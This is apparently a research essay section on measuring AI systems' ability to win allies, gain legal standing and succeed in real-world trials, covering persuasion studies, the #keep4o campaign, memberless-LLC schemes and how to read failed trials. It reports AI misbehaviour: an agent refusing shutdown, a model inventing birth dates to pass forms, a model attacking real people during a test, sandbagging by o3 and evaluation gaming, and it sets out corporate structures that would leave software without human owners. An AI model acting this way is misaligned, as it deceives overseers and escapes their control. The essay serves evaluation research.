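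One likely reason is that some tactics backfire. Participants were less likely to be persuaded when the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it maligned an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. A simple count of tactics combines those that help with those that hurt. These are only correlations, though, and the AI may have appealed to guilt because someone was already resisting. Both versions could also make ordinary arguments, which may account for most of the persuasion.

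The count is imprecise. The language model labelled 95% of clear examples correctly but only 57% of a set chosen to be difficult. That many errors could hide a weak link between tactics and success.

An assessor who only reads transcripts therefore learns what the AI tried, but not whether it worked. She might worry about an AI that tries to make people feel guilty and approve a polite one that raises just as much money. Transcripts are still good evidence of how inclined an AI is to manipulate, and Akbulut and colleagues consider manipulation harmful even when it fails. To measure influence, though, she has to record what the listener did next. She also needs real listeners, because the share of replies with manipulative tactics more than doubled in separate tests with simulated users.

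Participants in India also differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States on 22 of 24 comparisons, so an AI's success in one country is a poor guide to its success in another.

### Eight weeks of quiet argument

An AI with plenty of time might be able to influence people gradually, without any memorable conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot similar to ChatGPT and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 of these users into three groups.

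For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. It mentioned the policy only in passing, when it fit naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary version, and one of these groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points, while eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which is within the margin of error. On a more sensitive three-question scale, the covert effect was just detectable, at about a tenth the size of the open one.

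Basic income rarely came up, which was part of the problem. The chatbot mentioned it in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. This happened even though the researchers paid people to have at least ten conversations a week and, after five weeks, added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings.

However, more exposure did not seem to increase the effect. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the chatbot the most chances to persuade them. The third of people with the most predicted chances had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions did not change more. Weekly surveys also showed no clear growth in the effect over time.

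Comparing 1 point with 21 slightly understates the relative effect of covert persuasion. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some of the covert mentions were weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had given the chatbot a chance to make a covert mention within the previous day, the covert effect was about three times its overall size, although Velez and colleagues warn against treating this comparison as causal. The open conversation's effect would probably have faded too. If it shrank in the same proportion as the opinion changes that Hackenburg and colleagues measured again months later, about 3 of the 21 points would remain.

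The experiment is good evidence that occasional hints have little cumulative effect, but much weaker evidence against slow influence in general, because the chatbot was not trying to make itself more useful or win anyone's loyalty. The researchers also kept its arguments mild to avoid suspicion, and they note that a company could train a model to be more persuasive.

Although these arguments were mild, the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it to a friend. A shopkeeper's recommendation would help an AI bookkeeper win allies. The AI would probably gain more supporters by keeping accurate books for eight weeks than by slipping political opinions into its messages.

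### Paid strangers with little to lose

Unlike the Reddit users whom researchers targeted with AI-written comments in a much-criticised experiment, all these participants had agreed to take part. They were also paid for their time, whereas an AI seeking allies would have to get people's attention itself. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most research on AI persuasion relies on this kind of enforced exposure and does not examine whether people find such outreach legitimate.

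The number of people an AI can persuade depends heavily on how many will talk to it. Suppose an AI writes to 10,000 shopkeepers about a petition, and 2% of them are willing to discuss it for seven minutes. If each conversation raises the chance of signing by 12.8 percentage points, as in the first petition experiment, the AI gains about 26 signatures. If everyone talked to it, as paid participants do, it would gain 1,280. An AI can easily write to a great many people, but spam filters and irritated recipients limit how much that helps.

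The participants also risked very little, such as a £1 bonus, whereas a shopkeeper who guarantees an AI's loan could lose her savings. No one in the experiments tried to change their minds back. Outside an experiment, the shopkeeper might talk to her accountant, her family or a rival bookkeeper before she signed, and any of them might advise against it.

The experiments could also underestimate an AI's ability to win allies. They mostly paired strangers for one conversation on a subject the researchers had chosen, while an AI in business could decide whom to approach, come back many times and learn what each person wants. It could also reward people for helping. The shopkeeper may recommend the bookkeeping service because it saves her money, or because each new customer earns her a free month. None of these experiments let an AI pay for help or exchange favours, although many human alliances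 work that way.

Some of the findings probably apply to winning allies. An AI that has someone's attention can make a strong case in writing and often get a small favour. The experiments provide much less evidence about whether it could get that attention, or keep the person's support once helping required a large sacrifice.

### Missing an AI when it's gone

Emotional attachment is another reason people might keep helping an AI. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal calculations to create versions that ranged from cold and formal to very friendly. The friendly versions joked, claimed to have feelings and expressed interest in building a relationship.

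Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Those with friendly versions rated their sadness about 6 points higher on a 100-point scale than those with cold ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week on average across all versions, mainly because of a jump in the last week, when people were about to lose daily access.

At first, participants found the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but the gap had shrunk to 4 points by the twentieth session. People also felt less understood as the weeks went on. Their attachment grew even though they found the AI less rewarding, so an assessor who measured only how much users liked it would miss the growing attachment.

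Time spent with an AI may affect people's feelings toward it more than how much it knows about them. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked an AI for relationship advice on five consecutive days. Some versions of the AI remembered earlier conversations or knew the user's answers to a personal survey. Changes in how close people felt to the AI came more from repeated use than from this personal information.

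People can also stay attached to an AI after trying to leave it. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) describes young adults who broke up with an AI partner and went back because they felt lonely. One of them compared the relationship to taking drugs.

Going back to an AI companion does not show that someone would help it, however. These people were meeting a need of their own, and the studies did not test whether they would give up money for the AI or defend it in an argument. Even a good test of attachment takes a long time. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) recommends a trial long enough for the novelty to wear off, such as several months, with a record of how often people use the system. It also recommends interrupting access to see how people react, and asking them whether the relationship matters to them. To identify allies,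 an assessor would also have to see what people do for the AI when helping requires a sacrifice.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI carried out something like this interruption by accident in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT for most users. Many protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought the model back as an option. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice.

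Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from nine days of the first protest. In about 27% of them, users expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, for example by describing it as a friend, and in about 13%, users said they depended on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts contained both. Lai also found that anger at losing the choice of model helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

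The campaign continued long after that first protest. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026, which includes time after GPT-4o's retirement. During those months, a member of OpenAI's staff publicly insulted the model and said he hoped it would die soon.

Keep4o therefore looks more like an alliance than anything in the experiments. People publicly defended a model, some apparently for months and despite ridicule, and its owner changed course at least once. Andon Labs, by contrast, could replace the models that ran its shop and café whenever it liked.

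There are good reasons not to read too much into it. Most users risked only some time and embarrassment. Many were defending a product they paid for and found useful, as customers might campaign to save a favourite television programme. The posts Lai studied came from only 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their feelings when they write for an audience. OpenAI eventually retired the model anyway.

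Both researchers studied users' public posts, not their private conversations with GPT-4o, so their results cannot show whether the model encouraged anyone to defend it. Users may have defended it without encouragement. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. A company could produce such a model just by training it to please its users. An AI could then gain defenders without seeking them, and it would pass a test of whether it tries to recruit people.

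Keep4o was also not a full coalition between people and an AI. The users coordinated with one another, but a coalition would require the AI and its human partners to agree on what each would do and then do it. AI agents in Vending-Bench Arena made such agreements with one another, and at least one agent broke its agreement.

One-to-one experiments provide little evidence about whether an AI could hold a coalition together. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that their manipulation studies only partly address influence over groups. An AI bookkeeper might persuade a shopkeeper, her landlord and a local councillor separately, then find that the landlord wants higher rents and the other two want lower ones. To test whether it could keep all three on its side, an assessor would need a group of people with real interests at stake, and enough time for disagreements to develop.

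## Can an AI's ability to gain legal standing be tested?

Assessors can test only part of an AI's ability to gain legal standing. They can safely test whether it can draft a contract, fill in a company registration or persuade a willing participant to sign on its behalf. They can't find out in a sandbox whether it would succeed in gaining legal standing, because a company or a lease exists only if real institutions recognise it. For example, no bank would open an account for a company that was registered only in a simulated registry.

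Legal standing also depends on factors outside the AI, such as the law. If a legislature legalized companies run entirely by AI, a system that couldn't openly run one before could do so without any change in its abilities. Any test result therefore applies only to a particular place and date.

### Acting through a person or a company

The easiest route, which needs no new law, is for an AI to act for a person or company that already has legal standing (the principal). If a shopkeeper has an AI order printer paper, she is the buyer and owes the money, whether or not she read the order. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two computer programs can form a contract even if no person looked at the terms. The act calls such programs electronic agents, but they are tools of the people who use them and gain no rights under the contract.

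An AI can still have a lot of influence this way. If the shopkeeper signs whatever it recommends, the AI in effect chooses her suppliers, staff and bank. But she can end the arrangement by changing a password, so a test would mostly need to measure how well the AI can find a willing principal and keep her trust.

### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, argues that American law already offers software something close to legal standing of its own. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, Bayern (2014) pointed out that Bitcoin lets software hold and spend money without a bank, and suggested that a company without owners could give software a legal existence too. His plan uses a limited liability company (LLC), a common American form of business whose owners, called members, are not normally liable for its debts.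 A private contract called an operating agreement sets out how the members run the company.

Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes four steps:

1. A founder sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the company adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do whatever a particular software system decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any hardware that belongs to the system and any intellectual property rights over it.
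4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company is the legal person, not the software. The company can own property, make contracts and sue, and its operating agreement gives legal effect to the software's decisions. The software couldn't buy a house itself, but the company could buy one that the software picked.

The software running the company need not be intelligent. Bayern suggests that a simple program that brokers cloud computing would be enough, as long as it could hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit can lose by default. The company would have to obey the same regulations as any other, and the state could still take steps to dissolve it.

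The fourth step is the most controversial, and Bayern offers two ways to avoid it. In the first, the founder creates two companies, makes each a member of the other, and withdraws from both. Each company's only member is then the other company, so no human owns either.

The second way keeps human members but makes them powerless. In Bayern's example, a company recruits 1,000 strangers as members, requires 990 of them to agree to any new decision, and pays 20 of them to promise to vote no. If those 20 keep their promise, at most 980 members can vote yes, which is too few to overrule the software. Four people who support the project could get a similar result by requiring unanimity and promising one another not to interfere.

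Bayern sees little value in a simpler design in which the founder stays on as an ordinary sole member. The founder could rewrite the operating agreement at any time and take the company's money, so the software would gain no real independence.

He also argues that the plan only has to work in one state. American courts generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed, so a memberless company that was valid there could probably operate elsewhere. In a post for the University of Oxford's law faculty, Bayern (2019) concludes that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such companies.

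### Would the courts stop it?

Matthew Scherer, the critic Bayern mainly replies to, thinks courts would not let a company continue after its only member has left. New York's statute, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", so on Scherer's reading a company with nobody in it is no longer an LLC. He also points to passages written on the assumption that members or managers will run the company. His broader argument is that legislators never intended companies without people and that judges would treat them as an abuse of the statute.

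Bayern replies that a definition doesn't override a statute's working rules. Under New York's rules, an LLC that loses its last member normally dissolves, but the statute allows exceptions, so an LLC can exist without members for at least some time. Virginia's statute provides for an LLC that starts with no members. Bayern adds that single-owner companies also once looked like a loophole and are now ordinary.

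The New York example doesn't fully support Bayern's argument, because a judge could accept a short period without members and still refuse to let a company go on without them forever. This objection is weaker against the two companies that own each other, because each always has a member.

A court also can't act until somebody brings it a case, and an opponent would first have to discover that software controlled the company. Operating agreements are private, and under the model law that many states have followed, the public filing contains only basic details such as the company's name and address. A founder could even name a false member, which is fraud but hard to detect.

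In *Algorithmic Entities*, a paper about legal entities that no human controls, LoPucki (2018) wrote that human survival might depend on stopping Bayern's idea. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over entities that people control. A company would also give an algorithm an identity under which it could trade and build up wealth without anyone knowing it was an algorithm.

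This secrecy makes LoPucki's warning very hard to test. An assessor can ask an AI to run a company openly, but she would have to let it deceive real banks and officials to learn whether it could hide behind one.

### Laws against AI personhood

Several American states, including Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), have passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts at least nine states that have introduced or enacted laws denying AI consciousness, personhood or moral status. The Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged Utah's law in court.

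Tennessee joined them in April 2026. According to the legislative tracker FastDemocracy, the word "person" in the state's code now excludes AI, algorithms, software and machines of any type. In Tennessee House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026), one reason the sponsors gave was that companies had appointed AI-powered robots as chief executives.

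Laws like Tennessee's stop an AI from owning a building in its own name, but they don't obviously stop it from running a company that owns one, because Bayern's plan never required the software to be a legal person. They also leave an AI free to act for a human owner.

According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, Oklahoma's bill would not have affected corporations legally recognised before November 2026. The state's House of Representatives passed it 94 to 2. It seems to have gone no further, since HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported in June that Cody Maynard, one of the bill's sponsors, hoped to reintroduce new versions of some of his AI proposals.

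A bill in the Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*, goes much further. As introduced, it would cancel any appointment of an AI as an officer, director or manager of a company. It would also bar AI systems from owning or controlling property, including financial accounts, and assign whatever they earn to the person responsible for them. This would make it much riskier to put an AI formally in charge. But a human manager could still approve everything an AI suggested, and an outsider would struggle to tell that company from one where the manager makes her own decisions.

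Argentina may go in the opposite direction. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and put the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Yonathan Arbel, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib. The company would pay from its own assets for any harm its agents caused.

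Muñoz (2026) reports in *Sturzenegger defendió la reforma que abre la puerta a empresas con IA* that the bill would replace a companies law from 1972. Critics have raised concerns about liability, state control, money laundering and jobs. The bill stalled for a time. Ybarra (2026) reports in *Senado* that the government's allies in the Senate revived it in August. La Prensa's *El Senado retomó el debate sobre reforma de la Ley de Sociedades* (2026) reports that specialists who spoke to the committee disagreed about the bill.

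Arbel, Goldstein and Salib like the idea but think the bill leaves out too much. Without a public register of AI-run companies and their owners, someone cheated by an AI agent might never find out which company to sue. They propose an "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run, with public records of ownership and a secure digital key that identifies its agents. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that corporate personhood would hand AI a master key to the financial and political system. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib answer that AI agents are entering that system anyway, and that a registered company at least has assets for a court to seize.

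### The bank's question

Even if it won in court, a company without members would still need a bank account. A bank has to find out who controls a company before it opens an account, and a memberless company has nobody to name. If two companies own each other, a bank that traces the ownership of the first will be led to the second and then back to the first.

A bank could therefore turn away a company that a judge would have upheld. Bayern suggests using Bitcoin, which avoids the bank, but most landlords and employees want ordinary money. The version with powerless human members would probably get an account more easily, since the form would contain real names. The simplest arrangement, in which one person opens the account and lets an AI use it, would probably be easier too.

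These checks make an AI less likely to use a memberless company than the legal debate suggests. If an AI wants to rent an office and can find one person willing to cooperate, it has little reason to try a legally uncertain use of New York's LLC statute.

### Who signed for the shop and the café?

The real businesses that Andon Labs set up all used that simplest arrangement. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Luna chose the two full-time workers at the San Francisco shop, but Andon Labs, which had taken the lease, is their legal employer and guarantees their pay. The company says it does this because nobody's livelihood should depend on an AI's judgment alone.

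*On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, likewise says that Andon Labs "gave me a real lease, real employees". It lists a bank account among Luna's tools but says Luna can't open accounts on some communication sites, even with permission.

The trial therefore measured how well Luna used legal standing that other people had given it. The landlord could seek the rent from Andon Labs, and the employees could sue Andon Labs for unpaid wages. Nobody knows whether the landlord and employees would have signed with a company backed only by Luna.

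Sweden's labour authorities inspected the Stockholm café run by the agent Mona, and it passed, according to Lichtenberg. This is a good sign that a business with an AI manager can follow employment rules. But the inspectors were checking a workplace, not deciding whether Mona could be an employer. Only a person or a company can hold permits and employment contracts, so Mona could at most prepare the paperwork.

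Andon Labs also showed Fortune's staff an agent called Vendo, which bought supplies for a conference. When one of them asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a human, it refused. The refusal may have been correct, because the person asking might have had no authority over it. Vendo had also rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, so it may be harder to fool than Claudius was. But its refusal to shut down had no legal force, and its operators could still switch it off. In the kind of company Bayern describes, no owner would have the right to overrule the software.

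The agents in *Make Me a Million-Bench* started with bank accounts, so they never had to pass a bank's identity check. They met smaller obstacles on websites, where GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept terms of service and Gemini 4 Neon invented birth dates.

Accepting a website's terms creates a contract. Software can't be a party to a contract, so Astra would have been committing someone else. Its caution made legal sense, even though it held the businesses back. Gemini needed to enter a birth date, which an AI doesn't have. The honest course was to ask which person's details to use. Gemini invented dates instead, which got it past the form, but a website could close the account if it later asked for proof of identity.

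An assessor who counted completed sign-ups would rank Gemini above Astra, but counting only the accounts that would pass an identity check might reverse the order. The second count is a closer measure of legal standing, because standing is of little use if it is lost as soon as somebody checks it.

### Testing the parts

Drafting legal documents is the easiest part to test. An assessor could ask an AI to write a lease or an operating agreement, mix its work with documents written by lawyers, and have other lawyers look for mistakes without knowing who wrote which. This works well for routine documents but less well for unusual ones, because experts disagree about what the law allows. Bayern and Scherer, for example, could give opposite marks to the same agreement for a memberless company.

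Filing is also fairly safe to test. A cooperating registry could let the AI submit forms to a test copy of its system, or accept a real registration for a company that the assessor owns and later closes. A test copy could be quite realistic, more so than a simulated bank, because a registry that asks for only a few basic details has few judgments to make. For the same reason, success would reveal little about the AI's ability. Millions of people have registered companies, and many paid a small fee to have someone else do it.

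The most informative safe test is probably to see whether an AI can persuade people to take on a legal role, such as becoming a company's director or opening an account for it. The assessor could recruit adults who know that an AI will ask them to do this, then stop the process just before anyone signs. The AI's success rate would probably be too high, since participants would expect the researchers to protect them from debts and tax bills.

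Even a rough estimate of how many people would agree to be an AI's principal would be useful, because the AI needs only one. If 1% of people would agree, and their decisions were independent, an AI that asked 300 of them would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one person in 10,000 would agree, its chance would be 3%. A study of a few hundred people could detect the first rate but would have great difficulty distinguishing the second from zero.

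The study would not show whether a person who agreed to be a director would stay. A director may resign after getting a letter from the tax office in the second year, and an assessor can observe this only if there is a real company with taxes to pay.

It is harder still to test whether an AI could keep a company going without any human's consent. If the assessor remains a member, she can close the company if something goes wrong, but the software then has no real independence, and this is the version Bayern dismisses. If she leaves, she gives up the control that made the test safe. She would have to ask the state or a court to dissolve a company that might by then have employees and debts.

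She can't settle the legal question in advance either, because courts generally rule on real disputes, so a ruling would require an actual company and an opponent willing to sue it. A ruling against the company in one state would also be less informative than a ruling for it, because its organisers could try again in another state and, if Bayern is right, would need only one state to uphold it.

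## What does a failed trial prove?

A failed trial shows only that one AI system, with particular tools and instructions, did not succeed in that trial. To conclude that the system lacks an ability, an assessor must rule out several other explanations and observe many more failures than trials with real money have produced so far. A success is easier to interpret, although a single one may be luck.

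### Why did the AI find no clients?

Suppose an assessor gives an AI bookkeeper $1,000 and a month to find ten paying clients, and it finds none. She can look for the cause in the logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) lists signals that point to particular causes, such as error messages or refusal phrases. The table lists signals of this kind for the bookkeeper, along with a second run that could check each explanation.

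| Explanation | What the logs might show | A second run that would help |
|---|---|---|
| It can't do the job | Working tools and time to spare, but poor offers or the same failed pitch again and again | Better instructions or different software, to see whether anything helps |
| It had too little time, money or tooling | "Command not found" errors, or steady progress until the budget ran out | The same task with the missing tool or twice the budget |
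| An obstacle stopped it | Repeated attempts at a login page or a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots | A person clears the obstacle and the AI carries on |
| It declined on principle | Phrases like "I cannot", or a drift into unrelated work | The owner gives explicit permission, or a person does the disputed step |
| It judged inaction best | A comparison of costs with likely sales, then very little activity | A scoring rule under which an idle business loses |
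| It held back because it suspected a test | Words like "test" or "scenario", or no sign at all | The same task with fewer clues that it is a test |

Of the possible reasons for a failed trial, inability is the hardest to establish because it leaves no distinctive trace. An assessor can find a missing tool in the logs, but she can infer inability only after checking for every other cause. A run can also fail for several reasons at once. An AI given the missing tool may then get stuck at a CAPTCHA, and if it gets past that, it may turn out to be bad at selling.

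### Faults in the test

AI agents often fail trials because of faults in the test itself. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* reports that in many evaluations, errors in using tools account for half or more of the failed tasks. In one cybersecurity test, researchers raised the score by 10% just by installing missing software. In another test, a scoring bug made Claude Sonnet 4.5 look 16% worse than it was.

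The same paper examines the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service test, and finds faults in 25 of them. In nine, the official answer contradicted the airline's written policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, the average chance of completing a task in all five attempts was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% without the faulty tasks. The researchers started with tasks that almost every agent had failed, so removing the faulty ones was likely to raise the score, but they also checked each task by hand. A team at Amazon reviewing the same 50 tasks agreed with them on 41.

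A trial with real customers can fail because the payment page doesn't work or because the trial ends too soon. On one set of simulated cyberattacks, each tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could process raised its score by roughly the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. Sales may not respond in the same way, since an AI bookkeeper spends much of its time waiting for shopkeepers to reply. Still, failure on a small token budget is weak evidence of how a model would do on a large one.

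### Refusals that are hard to spot

Dubois and colleagues investigated an unexpectedly low score on a set of hacking challenges. They read some of the transcripts and found that the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or had stopped halfway. They then searched all the transcripts for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search found a few refusals but missed others, because models phrase refusals in many different ways.

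The researchers therefore had a language model sort the transcripts into four groups:

- The agent made an honest attempt.
- It objected to part of the task but still made real progress.
- It avoided the task without openly refusing.
- It kept refusing and never tried.

The sorting was 99% accurate when checked against a researcher's own labels on 400 samples. Some agents had given up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken, and Dubois and colleagues counted this as avoiding the task. That makes sense if the challenge is known to be solvable. It would be more doubtful for the bookkeeper, because an AI that sincerely believes no shop needs its service could write the same words as one that doesn't want to look for clients, so even accurate sorting might not show why it gave up.

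An assessor can partly test a suspected cause by counting how often it appears in successful runs, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* recommends. If login errors appear in eight of ten failed runs and also in eight of ten successful ones, they probably don't explain the failures. The paper warns against drawing causal conclusions from such counts without an experiment, which is why a rerun with one thing changed is useful. When every run has failed, the assessor has no successful runs to compare, and such a rerun may be her only way to check.

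Searches of logs can also miss cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into outsiders' systems during tests. The search found three, but the company later discovered that it had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity.

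### How many failures are enough?

Suppose the assessor has ruled out every explanation except inability and bad luck. If the AI's true chance of success in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n. To find how large p could plausibly be, she looks for the value at which a complete set of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

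Statisticians call this the 95% upper bound. A system with a success rate above the bound would fail every attempt in fewer than one in 20 such trials.

| Runs, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 15 | 18% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

*Make Me a Million-Bench* gave each of its three models five businesses. None made a profit, but any one of the models could still have a success rate of up to 45%. The 18% figure for all 15 businesses applies only to the average of the three models. To get the bound for one model down to 1%, Andon Labs would have to start 299 businesses with that model and see all of them fail, which would take $299,000 in starting money at $1,000 each.

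These bounds account only for bad luck. If a broken payment page prevented every sale, all 299 businesses would fail, and the assessor would get a low bound that applied only to an AI that can't take payments. She would learn almost nothing about how the same AI would do with a working page.

### When a 1% chance is enough

If an AI succeeds at a task 1% of the time, an assessor who runs 15 independent trials has an 86% chance of seeing only failures. But in 1,000 independent attempts, the same AI would succeed ten times on average, and the chance that it would never succeed is about one in 23,000. Even at a success rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

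Whether this matters depends on the losses from each failure. The agent in the App Store trial spent about $25 on building and submitting its app, so 1,000 similar attempts would cost about $25,000, plus the cost of waiting for Apple. Kapoor and colleagues point out that later submissions could reuse the accounts and software already set up. By contrast, 1,000 businesses that each risked $1,000 could lose almost $1 million, which the ten successes would have to earn back. A failed attempt can also cause other problems, such as making a bank suspicious of the next applicant.

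The arithmetic also assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model in one market tend to have the same ideas, write similar advertisements and contact the same shops. A bank with a policy of turning away AI-run companies will reject every copy's company.

In the extreme case, all the copies in a market succeed or fail together. Fifteen copies in one city then provide only as much evidence as a single run, and the upper bound is 95% instead of 18%. Five copies in each of three cities count as three runs, which gives a bound of 63%. Real copies are probably somewhere between this extreme and full independence, so an assessor who treats them as independent will be too confident that the AI can't succeed.

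The odds for the 1,000 attempts also change if the attempts aren't independent. If 100 copies work in each of ten cities, and each city has a 1% chance that all its copies succeed and otherwise none do, the chance of any success falls from near certainty to about 10%. But any city where the copies succeed would produce 100 successes at once. Copies that share what they learn may also succeed more often than separate trials suggest.

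### An AI that suspects a test

Evaluation awareness makes failures even harder to interpret, and it is now common. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of how it chooses to behave. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

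An AI can suspect it is being tested without behaving any differently. Anthropic used tools that examine Mythos 5.2's internal workings to try to find out how often this suspicion affects what the model does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the company judged that awareness of a test had influenced a real choice in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. A model that suspects it is being tested might try harder, take fewer risks or deliberately do badly.

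A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so the logs may contain no sign of its suspicion. Dubois and colleagues list how best to detect evaluation awareness as an open question in the field. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Even when a model writes down a reason for its behaviour, that may not be the real reason. During one of AISI's cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. So if the AI bookkeeper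 writes "this is probably a test" and then stops looking for clients, the assessor can't be sure that it stopped because it suspected a test.

The most troublesome possibility is sandbagging, in which an AI deliberately underperforms, perhaps because it expects a good result to lead to restrictions or retraining. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* cites tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes underperformed on science questions to stay in use. An assessor can usually find evidence of a missing tool or an open refusal. But an AI that sandbags well produces the same logs as one that tries and fails, so the assessor may conclude that it lacks the ability.

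This doesn't make sandbagging a likely explanation for every poor result. A simpler explanation for GPT-6.2 Astra's inactivity in *Make Me a Million-Bench* is that the scoring rewarded inactivity. An AI that wants influence also has a reason not to hold back, since it would give up money and customers it could have won, although it would give up little in a three-day trial with $1,000.

### Should assessors tell the AI?

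Kapoor and colleagues told their agent that the App Store trial was a test, partly because they expected it to guess. They also publish their trials, so future agents may read about them. Finally, telling the agent let them explain the rules, including that it could hand certain obstacles, such as CAPTCHAs, to a person. Otherwise it might have avoided asking for help and done worse than it was able to.

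Their main argument is that success shows capability whatever the agent believes, and this holds for institutional influence too. An AI that gets a loan from a real bank has shown that it can get one, even if it wrongly believed the bank was simulated.

The argument does not apply to failure. If the agent had never managed to submit the app, the researchers could not have concluded that it was unable to, because an agent that knows about a test can hold back or become too cautious. Keeping the test secret would not have solved this problem, since the agent might have worked out that it was being tested. Telling the agent about the test is therefore reasonable in a trial meant to discover what it can do, but failure in such a trial does not support a claim that the agent can't do something.

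### One success against many failures

No number of failed trials can fully prove that an AI can't do something, though one genuine success disproves it. More failures lower the upper bound on its ability, but only for the tools, budget and market in the trial, and only if the AI was trying. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody should draw conclusions about a model's abilities beyond the specific tests unless the developer can justify assumptions like these.

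A developer can act without knowing why an AI failed a trial. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) advises assessors to ask which assumptions rule out other interpretations of a result, but notes that action can sometimes be justified without identifying a single explanation. For example, a developer could reasonably keep an AI away from company bank accounts whether it failed through incompetence or caution.

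A success also needs checking. In some tests of online research, agents found the test's answers on the internet and copied them. In a business trial, a friend of the researchers might have been the only customer. Researchers can usually settle such questions from logs and sales records more easily than they can learn why an AI held back.

Even a genuine success may be luck. By the standard used for the upper bounds, one success in a single run rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want researchers to report, where possible, how the success rate changes with spending or the number of attempts.

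Suppose an AI has a 20% chance of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Over five attempts, it has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once, but only about a 0.03% chance of succeeding every time. A 20% success rate would often be enough for an AI that can apply to five banks and needs only one loan, but it would be hopeless for an AI bookkeeper whose client will leave the first time the monthly accounts are wrong.

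## Can the measurement itself cause harm?

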